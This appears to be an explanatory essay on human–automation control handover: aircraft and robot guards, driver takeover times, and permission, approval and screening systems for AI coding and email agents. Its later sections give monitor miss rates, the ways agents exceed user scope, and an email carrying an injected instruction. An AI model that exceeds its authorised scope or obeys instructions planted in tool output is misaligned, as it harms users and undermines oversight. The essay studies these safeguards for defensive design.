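The guard needs a second source of evidence, and the two must be able to fail independently. Two cameras behind the same window don't qualify, because dirt on the window can block both. When two sensors disagree, the guard has to disengage, because the disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is right. This was acceptable on the 737 MAX because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. If the robot can't drive safely without its kerb guard, it should stop when the sensors disagree, or carry a third sensor.

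A sensor known to have failed is less dangerous than one that gives a believable false reading. The redesigned MCAS can keep operating on one sensor if the computer has detected an electrical failure in the other. If the remaining sensor then gave a false reading, MCAS could issue only one command. This limit on its total effect is therefore a separate protection that works even when the sensing fails.

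That limit should apply to the guard's combined corrections since the danger began. On a two-metre pavement, the guard might be allowed to shift the robot by half a metre, however many corrections it makes. An operator steering back is evidence that the guard may be wrong, so it should never renew the guard's allowance. The allowance should renew only when the sensors all show a clear stretch of pavement.

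The override should be the movement people make when they are frightened. Pilots of the 737 MAX naturally pulled back, but MCAS bypassed the switch that would have let this stop it. If the robot's operator pulls the joystick back, the robot should brake, and the guard should not affect the steering until she deliberately turns the guard back on. She shouldn't have to work out which software is responsible, or hold the stick in place while she does. The robot must also remain drivable afterwards, since taking over is of little use once it is halfway off the kerb.

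The operator's override can leave some protections in place. If the bumper switch has stopped the robot against somebody's leg, the operator should be able to reverse the robot but not drive it further forward.

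## Returning control to a person in time

An operator who overrides a robot has already decided to drive, but she may be looking at another screen when the robot hands control to her. Software can take control quickly because it reads the sensors continuously and can send its next command within milliseconds. A person first has to find out what is happening, and the robot is usually handing over control because it has encountered something it can't handle.

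Most measurements of this problem come from cars. SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation by what the driver must still do. At Level 2, she must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, she may read or watch a film, but must take over when the car signals her to. At Level 4, the car can bring itself to safety without her.

### From the request to a steady course

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour) while its driver reads her phone. Roadworks close her lane 300 metres ahead, so she has ten seconds to take over.

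| Step | What the driver does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hears the request | She is wearing headphones |
| Look | Raises her eyes to the road | She reads the dashboard instead |
| Understand | Sees the closed lane and a van beside her | She sees the cones but misses the van |
| Decide | Chooses to slow down and move in behind the van | She hesitates between braking and steering |
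| Act | Puts the phone down, takes the wheel and brakes | She brakes too hard |
| Stabilise | Settles into the new lane | She oversteers and weaves |

Studies usually time the driver's response only until she acts. The common criterion, given by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, is that she has turned the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. If she does this after three seconds, she has 210 metres left in which to change lanes and steady the car, and the published time does not include either manoeuvre.

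Definitions also differ between studies. Maggi, Romano and colleagues compared the schemes in use in *When terminology hinders research* (2022) and found that an influential one from 2013 ends with the driver's first intervention, while SAE's continues until she is driving stably. They also recommend using "takeover" only for what the driver does and "handover" only for what the car does to release control. A designer has to plan both, since they happen at the same time.

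### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of measurements, combining 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 mean takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. The standard deviation of these means was 1.45 seconds, but individual drivers vary more. Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within individual studies.

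| Change in conditions | Effect on the mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | 1.35 s longer |
| Driver holds a phone or other device | 1.33 s longer |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 s longer |
| Driver watches or reads something without holding it | 0.29 s longer |
| Second request instead of the first | 1.00 s shorter |
| Sound instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s shorter |

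The figures for traffic and sound come from five or fewer studies each. The result in the first row makes sense because drivers use extra time to check the mirrors and adjust their seat. A slower takeover can therefore be better than a very fast one, which may be a panicked swerve. Age had no clear effect, perhaps because older drivers are more cautious and respond promptly even when they don't have to.

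A later meta-analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, also found that alerts shorten takeovers and longer warnings lengthen them. But it associates urgent requests with 36.7 percent longer takeover times and heavier traffic with shorter ones, whereas Zhang and colleagues found the reverse. Until somebody explains the conflict, designers shouldn't rely on urgency to make people take over faster.

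Drivers take much longer to resume control when there is no urgency. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, had 26 people monitor a simulated car or read a newspaper in it, and asked them to resume control in ordinary motorway traffic. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). People took longer when they were reading, and their times varied more. At the test speed of 70 miles an hour, the car would have travelled about 800 metres during the slowest takeover.

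Takeover times have been shorter in real cars than in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Those drivers were probably test drivers paid to watch the road, so the average is weak evidence of how quickly someone absorbed in a film would take over.

### Why an average makes a poor deadline

Suppose individual takeover times follow a log-normal distribution with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. Response times often follow this distribution, in which a few people are much slower than the rest.

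| Time allowed | Drivers who are too late |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 41 in 100 |
| 5 s | 9 in 100 |
| 7 s | 2 in 100 |
| 10 s | 3 in 1,000 |
| 20 s | 1 in 100,000 |

If the designer uses the average takeover time as the deadline, two drivers in five will miss it. Even with a ten-second deadline, about 270 in every 100,000 requests would result in a late takeover. The true number is probably higher, because some drivers will be asleep and this estimate comes from a curve fitted to alert volunteers. As Zhang and colleagues point out, published averages also leave out participants who never respond, because they have no takeover time.

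Allowing everybody 20 seconds isn't a full solution either. The car may not be able to detect its limits that early, and drivers may treat a request with no visible cause as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and recommend adapting the warning to the driver:

time allowed = predicted takeover time + buffer

The prediction would use factors such as the traffic, where the driver is looking and whether her hands are free. If the predicted takeover time is 2 seconds for a driver watching the road and 5 for one holding a tablet, a 6-second buffer gives them 8 and 11 seconds of warning. Liang and colleagues derive this average buffer by subtracting typical takeover times from the warning times that earlier studies recommended. It is a rough guide, because many of those recommendations were themselves based on average drivers.

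### The ironies of automation

How well a person takes over depends on practice as well as time, and automation removes the practice. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in chemical plants, power stations and cockpits, long before cars could drive themselves. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can. They leave operators an arbitrary collection of tasks that were too hard to automate, with little thought about how to support them in doing those tasks.

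One of these tasks is taking over control. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. An operator who takes over because something is wrong needs more skill than usual, but after months of watching a screen, even an expert may control the plant like a beginner. If the plant then oscillates, she can't tell whether the cause is the fault or her own clumsy adjustments.

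She also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge reports that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to act within seconds of an alarm has no time to do this.

The other task left to the operator is monitoring. Even highly motivated people can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour, so an automatic alarm has to do it. Somebody then has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write a log doesn't help much, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. And if the company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, she can't check its decisions as it makes them.

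Good automation can make a failure harder to see. A controller that compensates for a leak in a tank holds the level steady until it runs out of capacity, and by then the operator has a large problem and little time to fix it. Bainbridge concludes that "automatic systems should fail obviously". She also wants operators to control the plant by hand for a short period each shift or, if that is impractical, to practise on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice at work.

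*The ironies of human factors* (2025) takes up her argument from another direction, treating variability in how people work as an indispensable asset. For example, the driver who spends two extra seconds on her mirrors may lose the check that prevents a collision if a designer trains her to respond as fast as everyone else.

### Six pitfalls

De Winter and colleagues sort the problems of supervising automation into six pitfalls.

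| Pitfall | What happens | An example or finding |
|---|---|---|
| Lost awareness | The person no longer knows what is around her, or what the automation is doing | Drivers confuse which assistance functions are on |
| Deskilling | Skills fade without practice | After a break of one or two years, people did worse at a flying task for about 15 minutes |
| Unbalanced workload | Long boredom, then too much at once | A minor fault can trigger dozens of alarms |
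| Behavioural adaptation | People use up the safety gain | Ships with radar sailed faster |
| Misuse | People rely on automation more than it deserves | Drivers braked later with fully reliable automation than with automation that worked half the time |
| Disuse | People reject automation that would help | Drivers switch off lane-keeping because it annoys them |

The evidence that automation erodes skill and awareness is uneven. Loss of skill is plausible, but to prove it, researchers would need to compare a group that used the automation for years with one that did without. In one study, short-haul pilots flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, who land less often, but the two groups flew different aircraft. Awareness doesn't always decline, because a driver who has a reason to stay attentive can use the effort she saves on steering to watch the traffic.

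Designers also have to balance the risk of misuse against the risk of disuse. If a car requests help at every doubtful lane marking, its driver learns to ignore the requests or switch the system off, but if it requests help only once a year, she learns that she needn't be ready to take over.

### Should drivers share control or trade it?

Two of the paper's three authors disagree about the remedy. Abbink argues that traded control causes these pitfalls, and that a driver who is responsible for the car should instead share control with the automation, feeling its steering forces through the wheel. This would keep her involved and in practice, and let her tell when the automation is struggling. He accepts that traded control works in aviation, where pilots have advantages that car drivers lack. Airlines select and train them and put two in each cockpit, and pilots usually have more time.

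His most striking evidence is a simulator experiment in which the automation failed silently just before a bend. Drivers sharing control stayed in their lane, while all those who had handed it over left the road.

De Winter replies that this combines a complete sensor failure with the worst possible moment. In ordinary driving, he finds the benefits of shared control small. On a narrow road, it reduced the average distance from the lane centre from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres, but drivers sped up from 105.7 to 113.3 kilometres an hour. Physical guidance can make it harder for people to learn a movement, so shared control might cause deskilling too. The forces are sometimes too weak to feel, which leaves the driver unsure whether the system is on. If the driver's steering and the car's conflict over a lane change, the two push against each other.

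He also cites a simulator study of emergency steering round a pedestrian. Assuming that the automation steers correctly in 99 percent of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1 percent, he calculates these collisions per 1,000 emergencies:

| Who steers | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Shared control with strong guidance | 55 |
| Shared control with weak guidance | 228 |

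The first figure is the 1 percent that he assumed. The experimenters programmed the automation to avoid the pedestrian whenever it worked as intended, so the study shows how much drivers can interfere with a correct swerve, but not whether a driver who has been reading for an hour can deal with roadworks. Abbink would leave emergency systems out of the comparison, because they act briefly at the limits of human reaction and nobody relies on them for routine driving. De Winter accuses him of removing a counterexample. I think Abbink is right that emergencies and routine driving are different problems, though his own best evidence also comes from a rare emergency.

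Petermeijer, the third author, finds gaps in both sides' arguments. A driver's mind may wander even while her hands are on the wheel, and there is little evidence that holding it prevents this. De Winter's point that human error causes most accidents is also weak support for automation, since the law makes drivers responsible for nearly everything a car does. A test-track comparison used the same control program for shared and traded control, and in both the car passed very close to a parked one. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off. Drivers with shared control could correct the automation without switching it off, although they felt it push back. Drivers preferred shared control.

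The paper proposes that traded control suits simple surroundings, shared control suits moderately complex ones, and manual driving suits the most complex. It presents its curves as hypothetical. A useful test for choosing among these modes is whether the designer knows how much warning the person will get. On a fenced motorway, a driver can read if the car can stop itself. On a city street, where a problem may appear two seconds ahead, she needs her hands on or near the wheel. Traded control suits the delivery robot because it can usually stop and wait.

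### Designing the handover

Each measure below helps with particular steps in the sequence.

A request for the driver to take over should use sound or vibration as well as a visual signal. If urgent requests are possible, the car shouldn't let the driver hold a device, and a mounted screen is better for watching a film. A practice request at the start of a journey might also help, because people respond about a second faster to their second request, though nobody knows how long that benefit lasts.

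A takeover request should state its reason, such as "right lane closed in 300 metres", so that the driver knows where to look. With only "take over now", she has to search. Zhang and colleagues found that alerts indicating the hazard's location didn't shorten takeovers, but suggest that such alerts may improve what the driver does next. The request should give only one reason, since Bainbridge warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses operators.

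In a **gradual transfer**, the car fades out its steering over a second or two while the driver steers. This softens the driver's first overcorrection if both are steering toward the same path. If the driver lets go halfway through, the car should resume steering and start its fallback.

Hands on the wheel are weak evidence that a driver has taken control. According to Liang and colleagues, the time drivers need to get physically ready hardly changes between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. A better check would require the driver to look at the road and then make a deliberate input, such as pressing a button on the wheel. Until the driver has done both, the car keeps driving and the log records the car as in control. Under this rule, the operator who was helping robot 3 would not have become responsible for robot 14.

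Somebody will eventually fail to respond, so the system needs a safe fallback. Bainbridge suggests choosing it by how quickly a failure develops and how easily the process can stop. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If the operator has several minutes, she can work out what is happening and shut down by hand. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic, and the plant should not be built if a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

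Stopping isn't always safe, as with the delivery robot halfway across a road. For a car, reaching the hard shoulder is a better fallback than stopping in a live motorway lane, but the car has to change lanes by itself to get there. It must start while its sensors and steering still work, so the designer has to reserve time for the fallback as well as for the driver to take over.

### Displays that prevent mode confusion

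A driver can complete every step of a takeover and still be wrong about which functions she now controls. Suppose she touches the brake, which switches off the automatic speed control but leaves the automatic steering on. She may think she is driving the whole car, and then the wheel turns by itself at the next bend. Or she may think she switched off only the steering, and expect the car to slow for the lorry ahead when it no longer will.

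De Winter and colleagues define a mode error as an action that suits one mode when the device is in another. Such errors occurred before cars had computers, and one contributed to the *Torrey Canyon* oil spill in 1967, when the tanker's master found a lever in the wrong position. Mode errors become more likely as the number of modes grows, and when the automation can change mode on its own.

When a system divides control by layer, a single "autopilot on" light can't show who controls each layer. The delivery robot's operator could have a display with one line for each layer.

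| Layer | In control | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Agent | Continues to the customer's door |
| Manoeuvre | Operator | Passing the van on the left; the agent resumes after the van |
| Steering and speed | Operator | The robot stops if she releases the joystick |

The third column matters because many mode errors are mistakes about what will change next. The operator may know that she is steering now and still be surprised when the robot stops or drives on. A change in any line should appear where she is already looking, with a sound or vibration if it requires her to do something. Operators in the French battery experiment missed a correct mode display at the edge of their screen.

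Even a good display can't make up for having too many combinations of control. If three layers can each belong to either party, there are eight arrangements, and an operator may need only three of them: the agent does everything, the operator chooses the manoeuvre and the agent steers, or the operator does both. Removing the other five leaves fewer modes to confuse. In the car, touching the brake could switch off automatic steering and speed control together, provided that the driver is holding the wheel.

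### What vehicle rules require

Under UN Regulation 157, the older rule for cars that keep their lane automatically, if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before beginning its own controlled stop, except in a severe failure. Mercedes-Benz also promised ten seconds' notice with its first Level 3 system, which worked only up to 60 kilometres an hour on certain motorways.

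The speed limit makes that promise much easier to keep. At 60 kilometres an hour, a car covers 167 metres in ten seconds and another 46 while braking gently at 3 metres per second squared. At 130, the distances are 361 and 217 metres, so the car needs warning of a closed lane almost 600 metres ahead. Few car sensors can reliably detect one at that distance, so the car would need a map or a message from the road operator.

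Broader rules followed on 24 June 2026, when a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). They include UN Regulation No. 185, which applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Negotiators amended its fallback requirements shortly before adoption, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, the framework also covers vehicles without a "fallback user", the person who must take over on request.

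The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, wants that role to be clear and the same everywhere. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* adds that responsibility shouldn't pass to the user while the system is driving. China is preparing mandatory standards for Level 3 and 4 systems that also strengthen requirements for user training and information, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). Training is a sensible addition because a ten-second rule assumes that the driver knows what to do in that time.

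### Advice from a distance

A driverless taxi has no one at the wheel to take over, so it may call a person in an office. That person could drive the car remotely, as the delivery robot's operator does. But many companies prefer remote assistance, in which the person answers a question or suggests a path and the car drives itself. Waymo's safety chief told a US Senate committee in February 2026 that the company's remote staff give guidance and don't drive the cars.

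In remote assistance, the adviser still has to notice the request, look, understand and decide, but the car performs the last two steps of the takeover, which are acting and stabilising. Radio delay therefore matters less, and the automated system continues to drive if the connection fails.

The designer must still decide what happens when the car and the adviser disagree. The adviser can correct the car's interpretation, as with the robot that stopped at the plastic sheet. But if she suggests a path where the car detects a cyclist her cameras don't show, the car should refuse. A reasonable rule would let her reclassify an object or approve an unusual route, but not cancel the car's emergency braking.

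Draft UN guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs covers how cars can respond to instructions from road-safety agents, such as a police officer directing traffic. A car with a fallback user may transfer control to that user. Manufacturers may also rely on remote intervention or let the officer drive the car.

Remote assistance also depends on cars needing help at different times. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and some of Waymo's cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person, and that a surge of these requests had created a backlog. Twenty advisers who each take half a minute per request can answer 40 a minute, so if 400 cars send requests at once, the last one waits ten minutes. Hiring enough advisers for such a peak would leave most of them idle on other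 days. The car therefore also needs a fallback for when no adviser answers, and it should choose where to wait before it enters the junction.

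## Arbitration with AI agents that use computers

Waymo's cars only occasionally contact a person about a dark traffic light, but Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software, originally required its user's approval for every command and file change. This is a cautious default, but as Anthropic acknowledged in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it meant that users could not start a large task and leave it to run unattended.

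The model's requests take effect only through the surrounding software, so the software can hold or refuse any of them, regardless of the model's aim. But it can't make the model interpret the user's wishes correctly or check with the user when it should. Those abilities depend on training. Most ways of dividing control rely on both the software and the model's training.

| Mechanism | What the software enforces | What depends on a model |
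|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | The action waits for the user's answer | Describing the action accurately |
| Standing permissions | Rules allow or refuse certain actions | Accepting a refusal instead of looking for a way round it |
| Automatic screening | Nothing risky runs without a check | The judgement of the model that does the checking |
| Interruption | The agent takes no further steps | Understanding the user's correction |
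| Shared plan | No changes until the user accepts the plan | Keeping to the plan afterwards |
| User takes over the screen | The agent's clicks have no effect | Noticing what the user changed |
| Question from the agent | The question reaches the user | Realising that there is something to ask |

If crossing a limit would do lasting harm, the designer should enforce the limit in the software so that it holds even if the model misinterprets the request.

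### Approval requests and approval fatigue

An approval request lets the user veto an action before it happens, but it protects her only if she reads it. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless, and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

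To measure how well people check an AI agent's commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command, which could never run, in place of the real one. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6 percent), while Anthropic's automatic screening blocked it in 937 (89 percent). Requiring both to agree would have stopped 943, only six more than the screening alone.

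The testers also got worse as they went on. They refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This is approval fatigue, the habit of approving without reading. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, and people working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk are probably less careful than they would be at work. But those conditions were the same at the start of a session as at the end, so they don't explain the decline. (The testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest, which could explain some of it.)

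An agent that works for eight hours and needs approval every two minutes makes 240 requests. If the user takes an average of two minutes to notice and answer each one, waiting adds another eight hours, and the job takes sixteen. Nearly four fifths of the requests come after the fiftieth. If the user behaved like the testers, she would refuse about one in twenty dangerous commands from that point on. Letting the agent proceed after a time limit would shorten the job, but time limits led to some of Friday's mistakes.

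People seem to examine larger decisions more carefully. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39 percent of the time. This suggests that they read plans, though it doesn't measure how well they detect danger, since they may often reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. A designer can therefore ask the user to decide on a plan once, and then ask again only about actions that go beyond it or can't be undone. The request should state the effect, such as "delete 214 files from the shared folder, permanently", because few people can work that out from a line of code at a glance.

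### Standing permissions

With a standing permission, the user decides a whole class of requests in advance. For example, the user can allow the agent to run the project's tests at any time and forbid it to publish anything. The software compares each action with the rules, so a rule applies the same way to the three-hundredth request as to the first.

A convenient rule often allows more than the user has in mind. A rule that allows Python, for example, allows anything a Python program can do, including deleting files and sending them elsewhere. By June 2026 about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule allowing some system commands, and many of these rules were about this broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed. Users who are tired of approving each step will give the agent very wide permissions if the product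 offers no option between the two.

Rules are safer when they name what the agent may affect as well as the tool it may use, so "change files in this folder" is better than "run scripts". Another option is a sandbox, an isolated environment that the agent's commands can't reach beyond. Like withholding a card number from a browser agent, this removes the agent's ability to do certain harm, in this case to anything outside the sandbox. However, somebody has to configure the sandbox for each new thing the agent needs, and a task that requires the internet breaks the isolation.

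### Automatic screening

In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second AI model checks actions on the user's behalf. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the procedure.

1. Reading and searching run without a check, because they change nothing.
2. Edits inside the project folder also run, because the user can review and reverse them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of files.
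3. Other actions go to the screening model. A fast first pass answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. A slower second pass reasons about whatever the first one flagged.
4. When the screening blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software returns to asking the user.

The screening model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something it shouldn't. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, where somebody could have planted misleading instructions. As a result, it sometimes lacks relevant facts. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the screening model can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up.

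*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) defines two error rates for a screening system. The miss rate is the share of out-of-scope actions it approves, and the false-block rate is the share of authorised actions it blocks. Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 actions from its own staff's work, and misses on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. The last two rows of the table below apply those rates to a week of 1,000 actions, five of them out of scope.

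| | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| False-block rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| Harmless actions blocked in the week | 85 | 4 |
| Out-of-scope actions missed in the week | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The second pass prevents about 81 needless blocks but lets through about half an action more that should have been blocked. It is worth having if one such miss does less harm than about 155 needless blocks, which is probably the case when an agent tidies a folder but not when it changes a company's customer database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

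The miss rate is based on 52 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher rate, particularly because the check does not cover edits inside the project. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that screening is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that it let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's own experiment.

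In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the screening model had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) hasn't agreed to the agent overwriting the shared history. *Explicit authorization scope* addresses this by labelling an action as authorised only if everything it explicitly targets is on the list of things the task may change. In that paper, checkers did better when they had an explicit scope. The user can supply much of that scope in a sentence, such as "only my own branches, and only those older than March".

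Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may well have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, so the screening may explain only part of the difference.

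### Interruptions and questions

A user who has stopped approving each step can still interrupt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how approval and interruption change as users gain experience, using data from late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode was available. A turn here lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it stops.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
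|---|---|---|
| Sessions with no manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

People who trust the agent more also interrupt it more. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users moving from approving steps to watching the work. Someone who approves every action can object before it happens and has little need to interrupt. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and the two effects can't be separated in the data. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to supply technical information or a correction. Another 17 percent of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

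Watching an agent works best on short tasks. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1 percent lasted over 45 minutes. That exceeds Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching for rare events, which applies to programmers as much as to plant operators. Among actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 87 percent showed some human involvement when the task was simple and 67 percent when it was complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the classification sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

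On long tasks, much depends on the agent stopping by itself. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
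| To ask for passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Anthropic cautions that these may not have been the right moments to stop. An agent that asked about trivial choices and never about serious ones could produce the same percentages. To find out whether agents stop at the right moments, researchers would have to give them tasks with known gaps in the instructions, then count the gaps they miss and the unnecessary questions they ask.

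An agent can also keep working while it waits for an answer. If it is preparing a report and doesn't know which currency to use, it can ask, finish the text and leave the tables until the answer comes. This gains time, as Friday did when it postponed a meeting, and the delay does no harm.

### When a model should ask, proceed or stop

AI companies train their models to follow rules about arbitration, and some publish the rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires a "scope of autonomy" that the user and the assistant both understand. The scope covers the smaller goals the assistant may pursue, the side effects it may cause, such as spending money, and the points at which it must pause. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant confirms the dates, a hotel near Canary Wharf, a $4,000 limit and a 24-hour deadline before booking anything.

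The assistant must then keep to that scope, even if going beyond it seems to serve the user's interest. If the only convenient flights would bring the total to $4,050, it must ask. Every scope includes a shutdown timer, after which the assistant stops until the user confirms a new one. If the assistant passes work to other agents, the same limits and any order to stop apply to them.

OpenAI wants the scope to be as narrow as the task permits, but warns that asking about trivial actions could teach users to confirm everything automatically. It also suggests recording the scope in a structured form, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. This is useful for arbitration because the surrounding software can then refuse a payment that exceeds the limit, without relying on the model's memory.

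Within the scope of its task, the assistant should prefer actions that are easy to reverse, back up data before taking actions that aren't, and leave a clear record in case somebody stops it halfway. If an instruction looks like a mistake, it should check with the user before doing anything with serious consequences. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes the balance as filling in missing details while carefully controlling real-world effects.

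Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, relies more on judgement than on an agreed scope. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic recognises that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks. It wants Claude to look for ways to ask someone a question while continuing to work, or to make choices that are visible and reversible. It considers a pause most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

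The two approaches would usually lead to the same behaviour. With the $4,050 trip, an agent following either should ask before paying, and one following Anthropic's might reserve a refundable hotel room in the meantime. OpenAI's agreed scope is easier to check afterwards, because a reviewer can compare each action with the record. Judgement is more useful when something the scope didn't cover comes up, such as a rail strike on the day of arrival.

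Neither document proves how a model behaves, and OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. OpenAI published a revision of the Spec on 29 October 2026, organised around five values that include faithfulness to human intent, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

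### The user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang, whose work Anthropic cites, define five levels of agent autonomy by what is left for the user to do. They treat the level as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is.

| User's role | How the work divides | With a mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user directs the work; the agent helps when asked | She opens a message and asks for a summary |
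| Collaborator | Both plan and both do some of the work | She answers her family while the agent files receipts |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for her knowledge and preferences | It asks whether she still reads the gardening newsletter |
| Approver | The agent asks only about risky or specified actions | She approves a list of deletions |
| Observer | The agent works alone; she can watch and stop it | She looks through its log in the evening |

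The roles describe the user, so the "consultant" is the person the agent consults. They are more informative than "partly autonomous" because a designer can work out from them what the screen must provide. An approver needs a clear description of each risky action, and an observer needs a readable log and a stop button.

One person will often hold several of these roles during the same job. In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 studies of people working with AI and concluded that these teams do best when users can adjust autonomy and delegation from one phase to the next. So it makes sense to choose the person's role separately for each kind of action.

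### Clearing a mailbox

A user with 2,000 messages in her inbox asks an agent to clear it. Of these, 1,500 are newsletters from 60 senders, 460 are worth keeping but need no answer, and 40 need a reply. The agent gets different permissions for reading, drafting, deleting and sending because these actions differ in how much harm a mistake does.

| Action | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Allowed in this mailbox | Changes nothing, if the software keeps unread messages marked as unread |
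| Drafting | Allowed | A draft affects nobody until somebody sends it |
| Archiving | Allowed, with a log and an undo button | She can still find the message |
| Deleting | One approval for a whole list, and only into the bin | She can recover a message for a while |
| Deleting permanently | Unavailable | Nothing in this task requires it |
| Sending | Approval for each message | Nobody can take back what a recipient has read |

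The agent first proposes a plan to bin the newsletters, archive email that needs no answer and draft the replies. OpenAI discusses a similar request, to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional email. In its recommended response, the agent shows the user a list before unsubscribing and offers to archive email instead of deleting it. Our user wants the newsletters gone, so she accepts the plan to bin them.

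The agent then reads the messages and shows her the 60 senders, with the number of messages from each and a few recent subject lines. Grouping by sender saves her from reading 1,500 subject lines, but it can hide exceptions. An airline may have sent 30 advertisements and one ticket for next month. The agent should list such messages separately. It may overlook some, but she can recover them from the bin. She removes the airline and a museum from the list and approves the rest.

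The agent then drafts all 40 replies, and she reads, corrects and sends them one by one. Her approval should cover only the exact text and recipients on her screen. If the agent later changes the wording or adds a recipient, the software has to ask for her approval again.

If the software needed her approval for every step, she would get 4,040 requests: 2,000 to read emails, 1,500 to delete them, 460 to archive them, 40 to draft replies and 40 to send them. At five seconds each, answering them would take over five and a half hours, longer than many people would need to clear the inbox themselves. Under the scheme in the table, she makes 42 decisions: one about the plan, one about a list that takes perhaps five minutes to read, and 40 about replies, at half a minute each. Together these take her under half an hour.

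The software can enforce all six permissions, provided it controls the agent's access to the mail service. Some services may grant drafting and sending as a single permission, in which case the software itself has to hold back outgoing messages. The model still has to tell a newsletter from a ticket and write a sensible reply. It also has to treat the messages as information, so a message asking the reader to forward last year's accounts is a stranger's request, not an instruction from the user. Under OpenAI's rules, text returned by a tool has no authority unless the user has delegated some to it. If the model gets this wrong, the approval step before sending gives the user a chance to catch the mistake.

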